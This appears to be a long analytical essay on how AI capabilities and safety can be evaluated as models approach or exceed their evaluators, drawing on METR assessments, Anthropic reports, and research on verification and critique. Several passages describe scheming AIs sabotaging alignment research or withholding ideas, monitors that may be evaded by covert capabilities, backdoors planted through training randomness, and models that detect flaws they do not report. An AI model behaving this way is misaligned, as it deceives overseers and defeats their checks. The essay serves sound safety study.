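In Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, the case for inability rests on experts who can tell a feasible plan from an impressive one. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. The exercise had two scenarios with 16 participants each, and 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

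Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but asks what result would have shown otherwise. A company that doesn't name that result in advance can explain away any score.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard, developed with 23 experts, for reporting such tests. Companies should state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they decided in advance what would change their minds. If people graded a test, the company should describe who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. If an AI model graded it, the company should name the model and report whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other AI graders. Companies should also report how long they had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreements about them.

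With this information, a reader could ask whether the graders were qualified to recognise a good answer. Companies may withhold details that would help an attacker, but McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing those details to an independent body and publishing its statement. STREAM sets a standard for reports, not for the tests, so a company could follow it perfectly while describing a test that no longer measures anything.

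### Outside assessors with inside access

An outside assessor has less reason than the company to reach a convenient answer, but needs enough information to judge. METR has worked with Anthropic at several levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten working days with the model, a questionnaire, an interview and scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks. Both assessments depended heavily on the company's own measurements.

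METR's largest assessment went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from August to October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

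The assessors concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main public evidence is a version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

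The size of the estimate matters because Anthropic's threshold depends on the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model crosses the threshold when progress reaches, or should soon reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

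An estimate of 1.9 against a threshold of 2 leaves no safety margin. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. More careful measurement might not settle the question, because Anthropic's benchmarks are saturating too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

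Inside access changed what outsiders could learn. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that a reader who sees only the released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public August report, which put the acceleration below a factor of two, with the private version that METR read. In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

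The public still has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, as Bot Mutiny also reports. One assessor had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the assessor's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. Readers therefore have to judge whether an assessor is independent as well as competent.

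METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 before its November release and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the text, which METR then approved.

### Arguing from safeguards

The remaining reply is to accept that the model is dangerous and argue that people cannot use it dangerously. Anthropic now sells one model under two names. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that questions on certain topics would go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of Fable 5, and that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 was the same model with some of these safeguards lifted for a small group of users. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the same arrangement, with organisations applying for access to Mythos.

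When a safety case rests on a filter instead, the evaluator has to recognise dangerous requests and measure how many get through. Recognising them is easier than finding the limits of a model that may know more biology than she does. She can also learn from failures, since a company can fix a filter in days when somebody gets past it.

But the safeguards argument itself depends on an inability claim, that attackers cannot get past the safeguards. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical way around them. This is again a failed search, and its value as evidence depends on whether the searchers were as skilled and persistent as future attackers. The filters also do nothing if someone steals the model or a vetted user turns out to be malicious.

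When the danger is the model itself, the safeguards are monitors that watch what it does. Evaluators can plant known attacks to measure how many the monitors catch, but those attacks are only as cunning as whoever designed them. To rely on the result, Anthropic still needs the first claim in its August report, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation the report lists is that the models may have such capabilities.

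## Automated research that people cannot check

The evidence in a safety case comes from research, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research. Someone has to judge each result before anybody relies on it, and developers use the same judgements to train the systems and choose which version to keep. A grader who wrongly approves a result during training therefore gives it the wrong score and also teaches the system to produce more results like it.

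Suppose a system produces 1,000 findings, of which 300 are correct, and a reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. She approves 270 + 280 = 550 findings, and 49% of those are correct. The system is then trained with her approval as its reward, and its wrong findings become more convincing until she approves 65% of them. Wen and colleagues measured a change of about this size when they trained a model to answer questions about long passages. She now approves 270 + 455 = 725 findings. The system seems about a third more productive, but it produces no more correct findings than before, and only 37% of the approved findings are correct.

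### How soon an answer arrives

This risk is smallest when a quick test, rather than a reviewer's opinion, can settle the question. In the NanoGPT Speedrun, for example, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. An AI system can try thousands of changes and learn from every one, because the training time shows whether it helped. Other research questions take far longer to settle.

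| Question | What settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Does this change make training faster? | A timed run | Minutes or hours |
| Is this formal proof valid? | A proof checker | Minutes or hours |
| Is this line of research worth pursuing? | The results of pursuing it | Months or years |
| Is this philosophical argument sound? | People's judgement | Possibly never |
| Will this safety method work on later systems? | Trying it on those systems | After somebody has built them |

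Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research in a similar way. In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", which for Carlsmith includes mathematics, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or a calculation is correct. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the future, people mostly have to rely on thinking the question through, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

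Slow feedback is a problem even when it is clear. If it takes two years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will have doubled nearly seven times before anyone knows. A developer can't train a system on many results that take that long.

In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR later found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a constrained version of a speedrun.

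Fast feedback may not be enough to speed up progress if developers don't train on it. On WeirdML, a test of writing unusual machine-learning programs, Epoch AI did not find the acceleration it saw in other programming tests. Models take this test without outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change.

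### METR's judgement tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements and added tasks that require judgement. In one of the two tasks that Newsroom America describes, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. AI systems that could design good evaluations would relieve the shortage of people who can write hard tests.

METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results are compatible if a respectable attempt is enough to meet the bar, while a useful evaluation is one that METR would want to run.

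In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had tested the same kind of ability in September, with a set of rated conceptual arguments among its five tasks for Opus 5.5. No program can check such an argument, so people's ratings have to serve as the answer key. A model that judged arguments better than the raters would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

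For now, METR's staff are probably better than the models at both tasks, so their grades are informative. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks.

### Choosing which ideas to pursue

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) shows how much work it takes to get a usable answer key for research judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote several AI safety research proposals for each question. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared the two pairs' preferences.

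Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on only 53% of choices between two proposals, where guessing would give about 50%. If one proposal is always better and the researchers' mistakes are independent, each picks the better one about 62% of the time (0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53). After the discussions, agreement was 68% on choices the researchers felt strongly confident about. The two pairs had not talked to each other, so partners persuading each other would not explain the rise. Some early disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others were about whether a technique would work.

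Baig and colleagues kept only the confident choices in which the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 comparisons with 77% agreement. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of them, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance.

Fable 5 did better on 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 were among the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it.

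Baig and colleagues included only the clear cases in their 92 comparisons, but researchers deciding what to work on also face many unclear ones.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses conference reviews as a larger answer key. It reconstructs 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and labels each with the reviewers' scores for soundness. However, the reviewers had read the finished papers, so their scores may partly reflect how the experiments turned out, which nobody judging a proposal could know.

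There is also evidence that AI can learn this kind of judgement. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, asked eleven leading models to judge management research ideas from four levels of quality, and the models barely did better than chance. Models given further training on journals' publication decisions judged these ideas better than both the leading models and human experts.

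This suggests that slow feedback is less of an obstacle once a field has many past decisions to learn from. But Gong and colleagues' models learned what journals publish, which may differ from what is true or important. Safety research also has a much shorter record. Carlsmith describes it as a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback.

### How safety research can look good and be wrong

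Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Carlsmith wants AI to do much of it, because human researchers may be too slow and too few to keep up if AI speeds up its own development. The goal would be systems that safely do this research at least as well as the best human experts. To supervise these systems without slowing them down, people could review the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

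That arrangement depends on people finding the problems. AI tools can help reviewers, but Carlsmith doubts that such help would let ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automating alignment research could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessment, even if the AIs doing the research are not sabotaging it. They reason that alignment research includes many tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

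One such task is deciding what to measure. Nobody can safely give an AI system the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers measure something related, such as honesty. An error at this point could pass through three stages:

1. An AI researcher needs a test of honesty. It chooses situations in which a model breaks a rule and is then asked whether it did. Its human supervisors find this sensible. But the test covers only violations that the evaluators can confirm, so a model could learn to admit those and hide the rest.
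2. Other AI researchers try hundreds of training methods and keep the one with the highest honesty score. People rerun the experiment and get the same score. But choosing the highest score out of hundreds favours methods that teach models which violations the evaluators can confirm.
3. Another AI system combines forty studies that use this test and concludes that the company's models rarely deceive anyone. A human reviewer checks the citations, reruns several experiments and finds nothing wrong.

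Suppose there is a 20% chance that the test of honesty is unsound. If the forty studies had used forty unrelated tests, each with the same chance of being unsound, it would be practically impossible for all of them to be misleading. Because they share one test, the chance that all of them are misleading is still 20%, and another forty studies using that test would not lower it. The reviewer could check every study and miss the problem, since each accurately reports what it measured. An AI reviewer might miss it too, if it shares the blind spot of the AI that chose the test.

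Bowkis and colleagues also consider it hard to supervise the direction of a body of research. Someone has to judge whether each line of work is worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. In the example, that person would have to notice that all forty studies used the same test.

The problem is worse if the AIs doing the research are scheming, meaning that they secretly work against the people they appear to help. Carlsmith points out that such AIs might sabotage the research or hold back their best ideas, so reviewers would need higher standards.

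### What experiments can settle

Carlsmith replies that much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. AI systems could do much of this work, including experiments on evaluation itself. For example, they could run many experiments like Wen and colleagues' to find which kinds of help make judges more accurate, and people could check the results by counting the judges' errors.

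People can also evaluate the AI doing the research instead of each piece of its work. They can study how it behaves on tasks they can check and use this to predict how it will behave on tasks they can't. Carlsmith thinks this could be extremely powerful if the AI is not scheming.

Experiments could catch some of the errors in the honesty example. To test the measure from stage 1, researchers could train a model to hide only the violations that evaluators can't confirm. The model would still get a high score, which would show that the measure is unsound. But someone would have to think of this weakness before designing the experiment.

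Experiments are weakest at predicting how well a method will work on later systems. Researchers can repeat them on each new model, and a method that has worked on five generations is more likely to work on the sixth. However, the sixth may be the first that can recognise the test. Deciding how much confidence five successes justify is a conceptual judgement, and experiments on the first five models can't settle it.

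Research that makes AI more capable also involves hard judgements, so the same problems may slow it down. Companies would then have a commercial reason to solve them, and their solutions could help safety research. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because mistakes in other fields may matter less and the solutions may come too late.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* raises the possibility that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort goes into automating the latter. The commenter argues that developers can eventually tell whether capabilities research worked from measures such as revenue, and can recover from a failure and try again. But alignment researchers can also learn from failures, as long as the failures are small. The worry applies most strongly to a failure so serious that nobody gets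 a second attempt.

### More ideas than people can test

Good judgement about ideas matters more if AI makes them faster to produce but not to test. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month, tests them all and finds that one is right. With AI, it has twenty ideas a month, two of them right, but time to test only twelve. If it chooses at random, it will find 1.2 right ideas a month on average, a gain of 20%. If it always picks the right ones, it will find two. Most of the possible gain therefore depends on choosing well between untested ideas, an ability that current models lack on *TASTE*.

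Journals and websites that publish research would face a similar problem if papers arrived faster than people could screen them. They could limit how many papers each person may submit, which would be easy to enforce because nobody would have to judge the papers. But a limit would delay a prolific author's good work as much as weak papers, and it would not restrict the number of submitters.

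## Whether evaluation can keep pace

Reviewers could keep up with large amounts of AI-written research if checking a result took far less work than producing it. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) argues that it usually does. Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI, which planned to have AI systems do most of the research while people focused on judging it.

### Checking and producing

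People in many fields judge work they could not do themselves. Leike's examples include football fans, who can see which team is ahead, and shoppers, who can compare phones they could not build. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes more than 1,000 hours, while its four reviewers together spend perhaps 12 hours on it. Yet when separate committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on 77% of acceptance decisions.

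The committees' 77% agreement is weaker than it looks, because most submissions are rejected. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, random choices would produce 62.5% agreement, so 77% is about 39% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Two committees can also agree to accept a paper that is wrong. Leike claims only that it is easier to judge whether a paper will get into NeurIPS than to write one that does.

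*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) compares the effort of doing various tasks with the effort of checking the results. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. People can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a set of test cases in advance.

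According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If this is right, AI systems should overtake people first in the fields with the best checks, as they did in chess and Go. The widest capability gaps would then do little harm to measurement. But someone still has to prepare the checks, and these can contain serious errors, as FrontierMath's answer key did. The remaining tasks are the ones evaluators find hardest to judge.

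John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people can delegate work they do not understand. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Wentworth argues that a client who cannot tell that a request is impossible will not recognise a bad answer either. Looking for a better expert may not help, because it takes some expertise to tell a real expert from a confident fraud. Trial and error cannot fix the failure if the client never notices it.

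Suppose a doctor asks an AI system to design a trial for a rare disease whose symptoms fade every summer. She doesn't know about this pattern, so she never asks whether the plan allows for it. She could check every calculation and still approve a trial that makes a useless drug look effective. Wentworth recommends that the client learn more about the subject. Even partial knowledge helps, since a doctor who has treated two such patients might think to ask about the seasons.

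Wentworth also gives a counterexample from computer science in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. Critics in the comments reply that a checker does not need to handle every program, because she can reject any whose behaviour is unclear and ask for a simpler one. One participant objects that an adversary would look for programs that seem clear to her but are not. On this view, reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

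Much depends on whether the system is trying to be right or trying to get past the checker. Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that training a model for approval can unintentionally push it towards getting past the checker. Leike makes an exception for work designed to deceive, which may be much harder to check. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a new model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it. If a reviewer is afraid to run a suspicious program, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding the flaw.

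A checker can also reject some good work without much loss if AI can easily produce more, as Leike points out in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Suppose 300 of a system's 1,000 findings are correct. A strict reviewer who approves half of the correct findings and 1% of the wrong ones would approve 150 correct findings and 7 wrong ones, so 96% of the approved findings would be correct. This works well for someone who wants usable research, but it would score the system at 16% when its true accuracy is 30%. Leike also thought it unlikely that people could be this reliable without help from AI.

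### Judging objections instead of answers

It is hard to tell whether a program has any security flaw at all, but fairly easy to confirm a particular flaw that somebody points out. Marro and colleagues build a testing method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, on this difference. AI models write the questions, answer them and criticise one another's answers, and people settle only specific disputes. Each round has a questioner and an answerer:

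1. The questioner writes a question and its own answer.
2. The answerer may object that the questioner's answer is wrong or that the question makes no sense. If the judges uphold the objection, the question does not count. This "feasibility gate" stops models from winning with impossible questions.
3. The answerer gives its own answer or gives up. If it gives up, it loses the round.
4. The questioner either accepts the answer, and loses the round, or names a specific error. It must support the objection with a "witness", which is evidence that someone can check against a short passage, such as a counterexample to one step. It may also object that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check.
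5. The two models can debate the objection for up to five turns each. The models that took no part in the round then vote on it. A unanimous verdict stands, and people decide the other cases.

An answer counts as correct if no objection to it succeeds. Marro and colleagues then fit a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings. The probability that the answerer wins is:

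Pr = σ(β − α − δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the questioner's strength, and δ is how much harder the question is than that questioner's usual ones. If β is 2, α is 1 and δ is 0.5, the answerer should win 62% of the time. On an easier question from the same questioner, with δ at −0.5, it should win 82%. The model estimates the questions' difficulty from the results, so nobody has to label them as easy or hard. The curve is the same as in the Elo formula, and like Elo ratings, these ratings compare only the players in the pool.

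Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote a question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it, for a total of 2,464 pairings. Of these, 1,897 passed the gate, and the answerers won 1,226. GPT-3.5 produced a valid question in only 8 of the 44 areas, even with five attempts at each, while the four strongest models managed all 44.

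The ratings were consistent. Those that Marro and colleagues calculated from part of the data correctly predicted 92% of the remaining results, compared with 65% for always predicting that the answerer would win. The models' ratings as answerers also correlated with their scores in three mathematics competitions, at 0.82 to 0.85. But the four strongest models scored between 82% and 98% in those competitions and the other four scored below 28%, so most of the correlation reflects the gap between the two groups. The strongest models' scores are too close to the maximum to show whether the method ranks those models correctly, which is what evaluators most need to know.

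Marro and colleagues replaced the human judges with each of the eight models in turn to test whether the method would still work if the judges were far behind the models they were judging. With three of the models as judge, including GPT-3.5, the ranking of the answerers did not change. With each of the other five, two adjacent models in the ranking swapped places. The researchers conclude that judging an objection is easier than writing or answering the questions.

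But this was an easy test, because people had decided only 44 disputes about answers, about 2% of the 1,897 results, so replacing their decisions could hardly have changed the ranking. Weak judges also made odd mistakes. In one dispute, the answerer had confused two mathematical quantities and admitted it. Five models upheld the objection, but GPT-3.5 voted for the answerer even though its own explanation supported the objection.

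The main limit is that a wrong answer can survive criticism. In 1,201 of the 1,226 rounds that answerers won, the questioner raised no objection. If critics overlook half of the wrong answers, a system that is right 70% of the time will appear to be right 85% of the time. The best system in the pool faces only weaker critics, and critics that share its blind spots will miss the same errors. So with this method people no longer have to grade whole answers, but the share of wrong answers it accepts depends on how good the critics are. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that better critics may later refute an answer that survives today. Evaluators could at least keep the answers and test them again with each new generation of models.

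Marro and colleagues tested the method only on mathematics and warn against extending it to subjects such as ethics or policy analysis, where errors may leave no evidence that people can check. A treatment plan that will fail because of an unknown feature of the disease contains no visible mistake.

### Catching contradictions

An evaluator can sometimes prove that a system is wrong without a critic, an answer key or any idea of the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for answers that contradict one another. They examined three kinds of task:

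- **Chess positions.** A chess engine gave opposite verdicts on boards that were equivalent under the rules. When no pawns are left, for instance, turning the board by a quarter changes nothing about who is winning.
- **Forecasts.** GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse again, although a record can only stand or improve.
- **Legal decisions.** An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a serious crime to the defendant's record.

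Contradictions can also show the minimum size of an error. Suppose an engine gives White a 90% chance of winning one position and a 30% chance of winning an equivalent position. The true chance must be the same for both, so at least one estimate is off by at least half the difference, or 30 percentage points. Similarly, if 10% of a system's pairs of answers contradict each other, at least 5% of all the answers are wrong, because each contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer. The same arithmetic limits the average accuracy of two systems that disagree.

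Contradictions between a model's answers establish a minimum error rate but not a maximum. A forecaster who gives every yes-or-no question a 50% chance will never contradict itself on a question and its opposite, but its forecasts will be useless. A developer could also train a model to pass consistency checks, which would remove the contradictions without necessarily making the answers better. The evaluator also has to know how the answers should be related, so she cannot test for relationships that nobody has discovered. A doctor, for example, can test whether a model's recommendation changes when she converts a blood measurement into another unit, because she knows that it should not.

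Consistency checks can miss errors like those in KataGo's losses. Before KataGo lost its ring of stones, its confident estimates could have agreed perfectly from move to move and still been badly wrong. The result of the game exposed the errors.

### Waiting for the outcome

Outcomes can replace expert opinion outside games too. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report on a randomised trial with about 106,000 Swedish women. Two radiologists read each scan in one group, and radiologists working with AI read the scans in the other. The researchers then waited to see which women were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. The screening had missed many of these cancers, so the researchers could use the diagnoses to compare the two methods without anyone having to decide whose reading of a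 scan was better.

Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it, and did so without raising more false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than a panel's opinion of the AI's marks, because the panel might have dismissed correct marks on scans that looked normal, as the radiologists did in the Norwegian study.

Even a trial of this size did not settle whether AI reduces the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings. These cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but they are rare, and the difference was not statistically significant. Suppose there were 100 in one group and 88 in the other. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14, which is more than the gap of 12. The same 12% reduction would become statistically significant at about 500 cancers against 440, which would take a trial five times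 as large. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might also never have harmed anyone, and learning whether the AI saves lives would take many more years.

Driverless cars have a longer record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Evaluators can count crashes without understanding how the software drives, but someone has to decide which human drivers are comparable, and Waymo did this analysis itself.

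The crash count leaves out incidents that don't end in a crash. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a closed construction zone and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so the incident would not appear in its crash statistics.

The record is also too short to show whether the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. On American roads, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. Even if there had been no deaths in 270 million miles, an evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the human rate. By the time the cars have driven far enough, Waymo will have changed the software many times, and most of the record will come from older versions.

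Waiting for outcomes therefore suits frequent, moderately harmful errors, such as missed cancers and minor crashes, much better than possible catastrophes, where waiting would be unacceptable.

### Trusting the order of the scores

A correct ranking of models might be enough for evaluators, even without correct scores. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) treats the ranking as the real scientific product of a benchmark, and the scores as much less reliable. Hardt, a computer scientist, is also critical of benchmarks, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The interview examines why they drove progress despite their faults.

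The best evidence that model rankings can hold when scores change comes from image recognition. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built *ImageNot*, a dataset about the size of ImageNet but deliberately unlike it in other ways. The main designs that researchers had developed for ImageNet ranked in the same order on the new dataset, although accuracy usually drops sharply after even small changes to a test. The FrontierMath rankings likewise stayed similar when Epoch AI corrected the answer key and the scores jumped.

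Those image models learned from a fixed set of training images. Language models train on huge collections of text from the internet, so evaluators do not know which of them have already seen something like the test. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt works, describes this as a threat to the validity of rankings. Suppose one model can answer 75% of a test's questions and another 70%, but the weaker model saw a share s of the answers in training. The weaker model will score 70 + 30s per cent and overtake the better one once s is more than a sixth.

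Rankings also go wrong when a judge favours the kind of mistake one model makes, as in experiments by Goel and colleagues and by Fiedler. Even a correct ranking is of little use in a safety case, which has to establish whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, because a ranking only shows which model would help more.

### Evaluators with AI help

The original argument assumes that evaluators fall behind even with help from AI. Leike's evidence against this includes an OpenAI experiment in which model-written criticism helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. The model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people, so the result does not show that such help will still work once a system is far more capable than the people evaluating it.

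Leike also describes a way to measure whether a model points out all the flaws it can detect. Researchers train the model to predict whether an answer is flawed, and separately have it write criticisms. If its predictions identify more bad answers than its criticisms do, it is detecting flaws that it does not report. OpenAI found that this gap was surprisingly small but did not shrink as models grew. That is worrying for evaluators who hope that stronger assistants will automatically report a larger share of the flaws they detect.

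The software researcher Martin Monperrus concludes from the growing volume of AI-written work that we should "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker," and he wants automated checking for automated papers. This would solve the shortage of reviewers' time, but not the problem of AI checkers that share the AI authors' blind spots.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) propose testing how well people and AI work together. Most benchmarks instead test whether an AI system working alone can beat a person working alone, which Kulveit and colleagues think steers developers towards replacing workers. One of their suggested experiments would use real software problems to compare four arrangements: a person alone, an AI system alone, the two working together live, and the two taking turns. Researchers would measure the quality of the code, how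 often people rightly accept or overrule the AI, and whether people can do more without the AI afterwards.

The Swedish trial was an evaluation of this kind, since radiologists worked with the AI. The uplift studies that developers use in safety cases are too. Such evaluations often answer the practical question better than a test of the model alone, because people will be using the model. But they cost more, and results vary with the participants' skill.

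Testing teams of people and AI still requires judging their work, and a team can surpass its evaluators too. If the AI becomes good enough that the people add nothing, testing the team is just a more expensive way to test the AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue for testing teams mainly because of its effects on society, not as a solution to the capability gap, and they would keep tests of AI systems working alone.

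### Which reply fits which task

These approaches work in different places, and several tasks can use more than one.

| Kind of task | What can replace the evaluator's own judgement | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Games, formal proofs, making programs faster | The rules, a proof checker or a clock | The test may measure the wrong thing |
| Mathematics in prose, computer code | Specific objections that people can confirm | Critics may miss the error |
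| Forecasts | Contradictions now, events later | Consistent errors stay hidden until the event |
| Screening for disease, driving | Outcomes over many cases | Results come late, and rare harms may not show up |
| Choosing between similar models | A ranking | Leaked questions or a biased judge can reverse it |
| Unusual medical treatments | A trial, if somebody runs one | If nobody tries the treatment, there is no outcome |
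| Philosophical arguments, research plans, safety of future systems | Little beyond people's judgement, with AI criticism | Convincing errors may survive |

Evaluation is most likely to fail for tasks in the last two rows, but a task can move to a different row. An unusual treatment becomes much easier to evaluate once enough patients have received it, as does a mathematical argument once somebody has written it in Lean. Carlsmith hopes for a similar change in alignment research, where AI systems would do the checkable work first and people would use the results to supervise AI on the conceptual work. This will work only if the checkable research produces better ways to judge arguments before anyone has to rely on the AI's answers to the conceptual questions.
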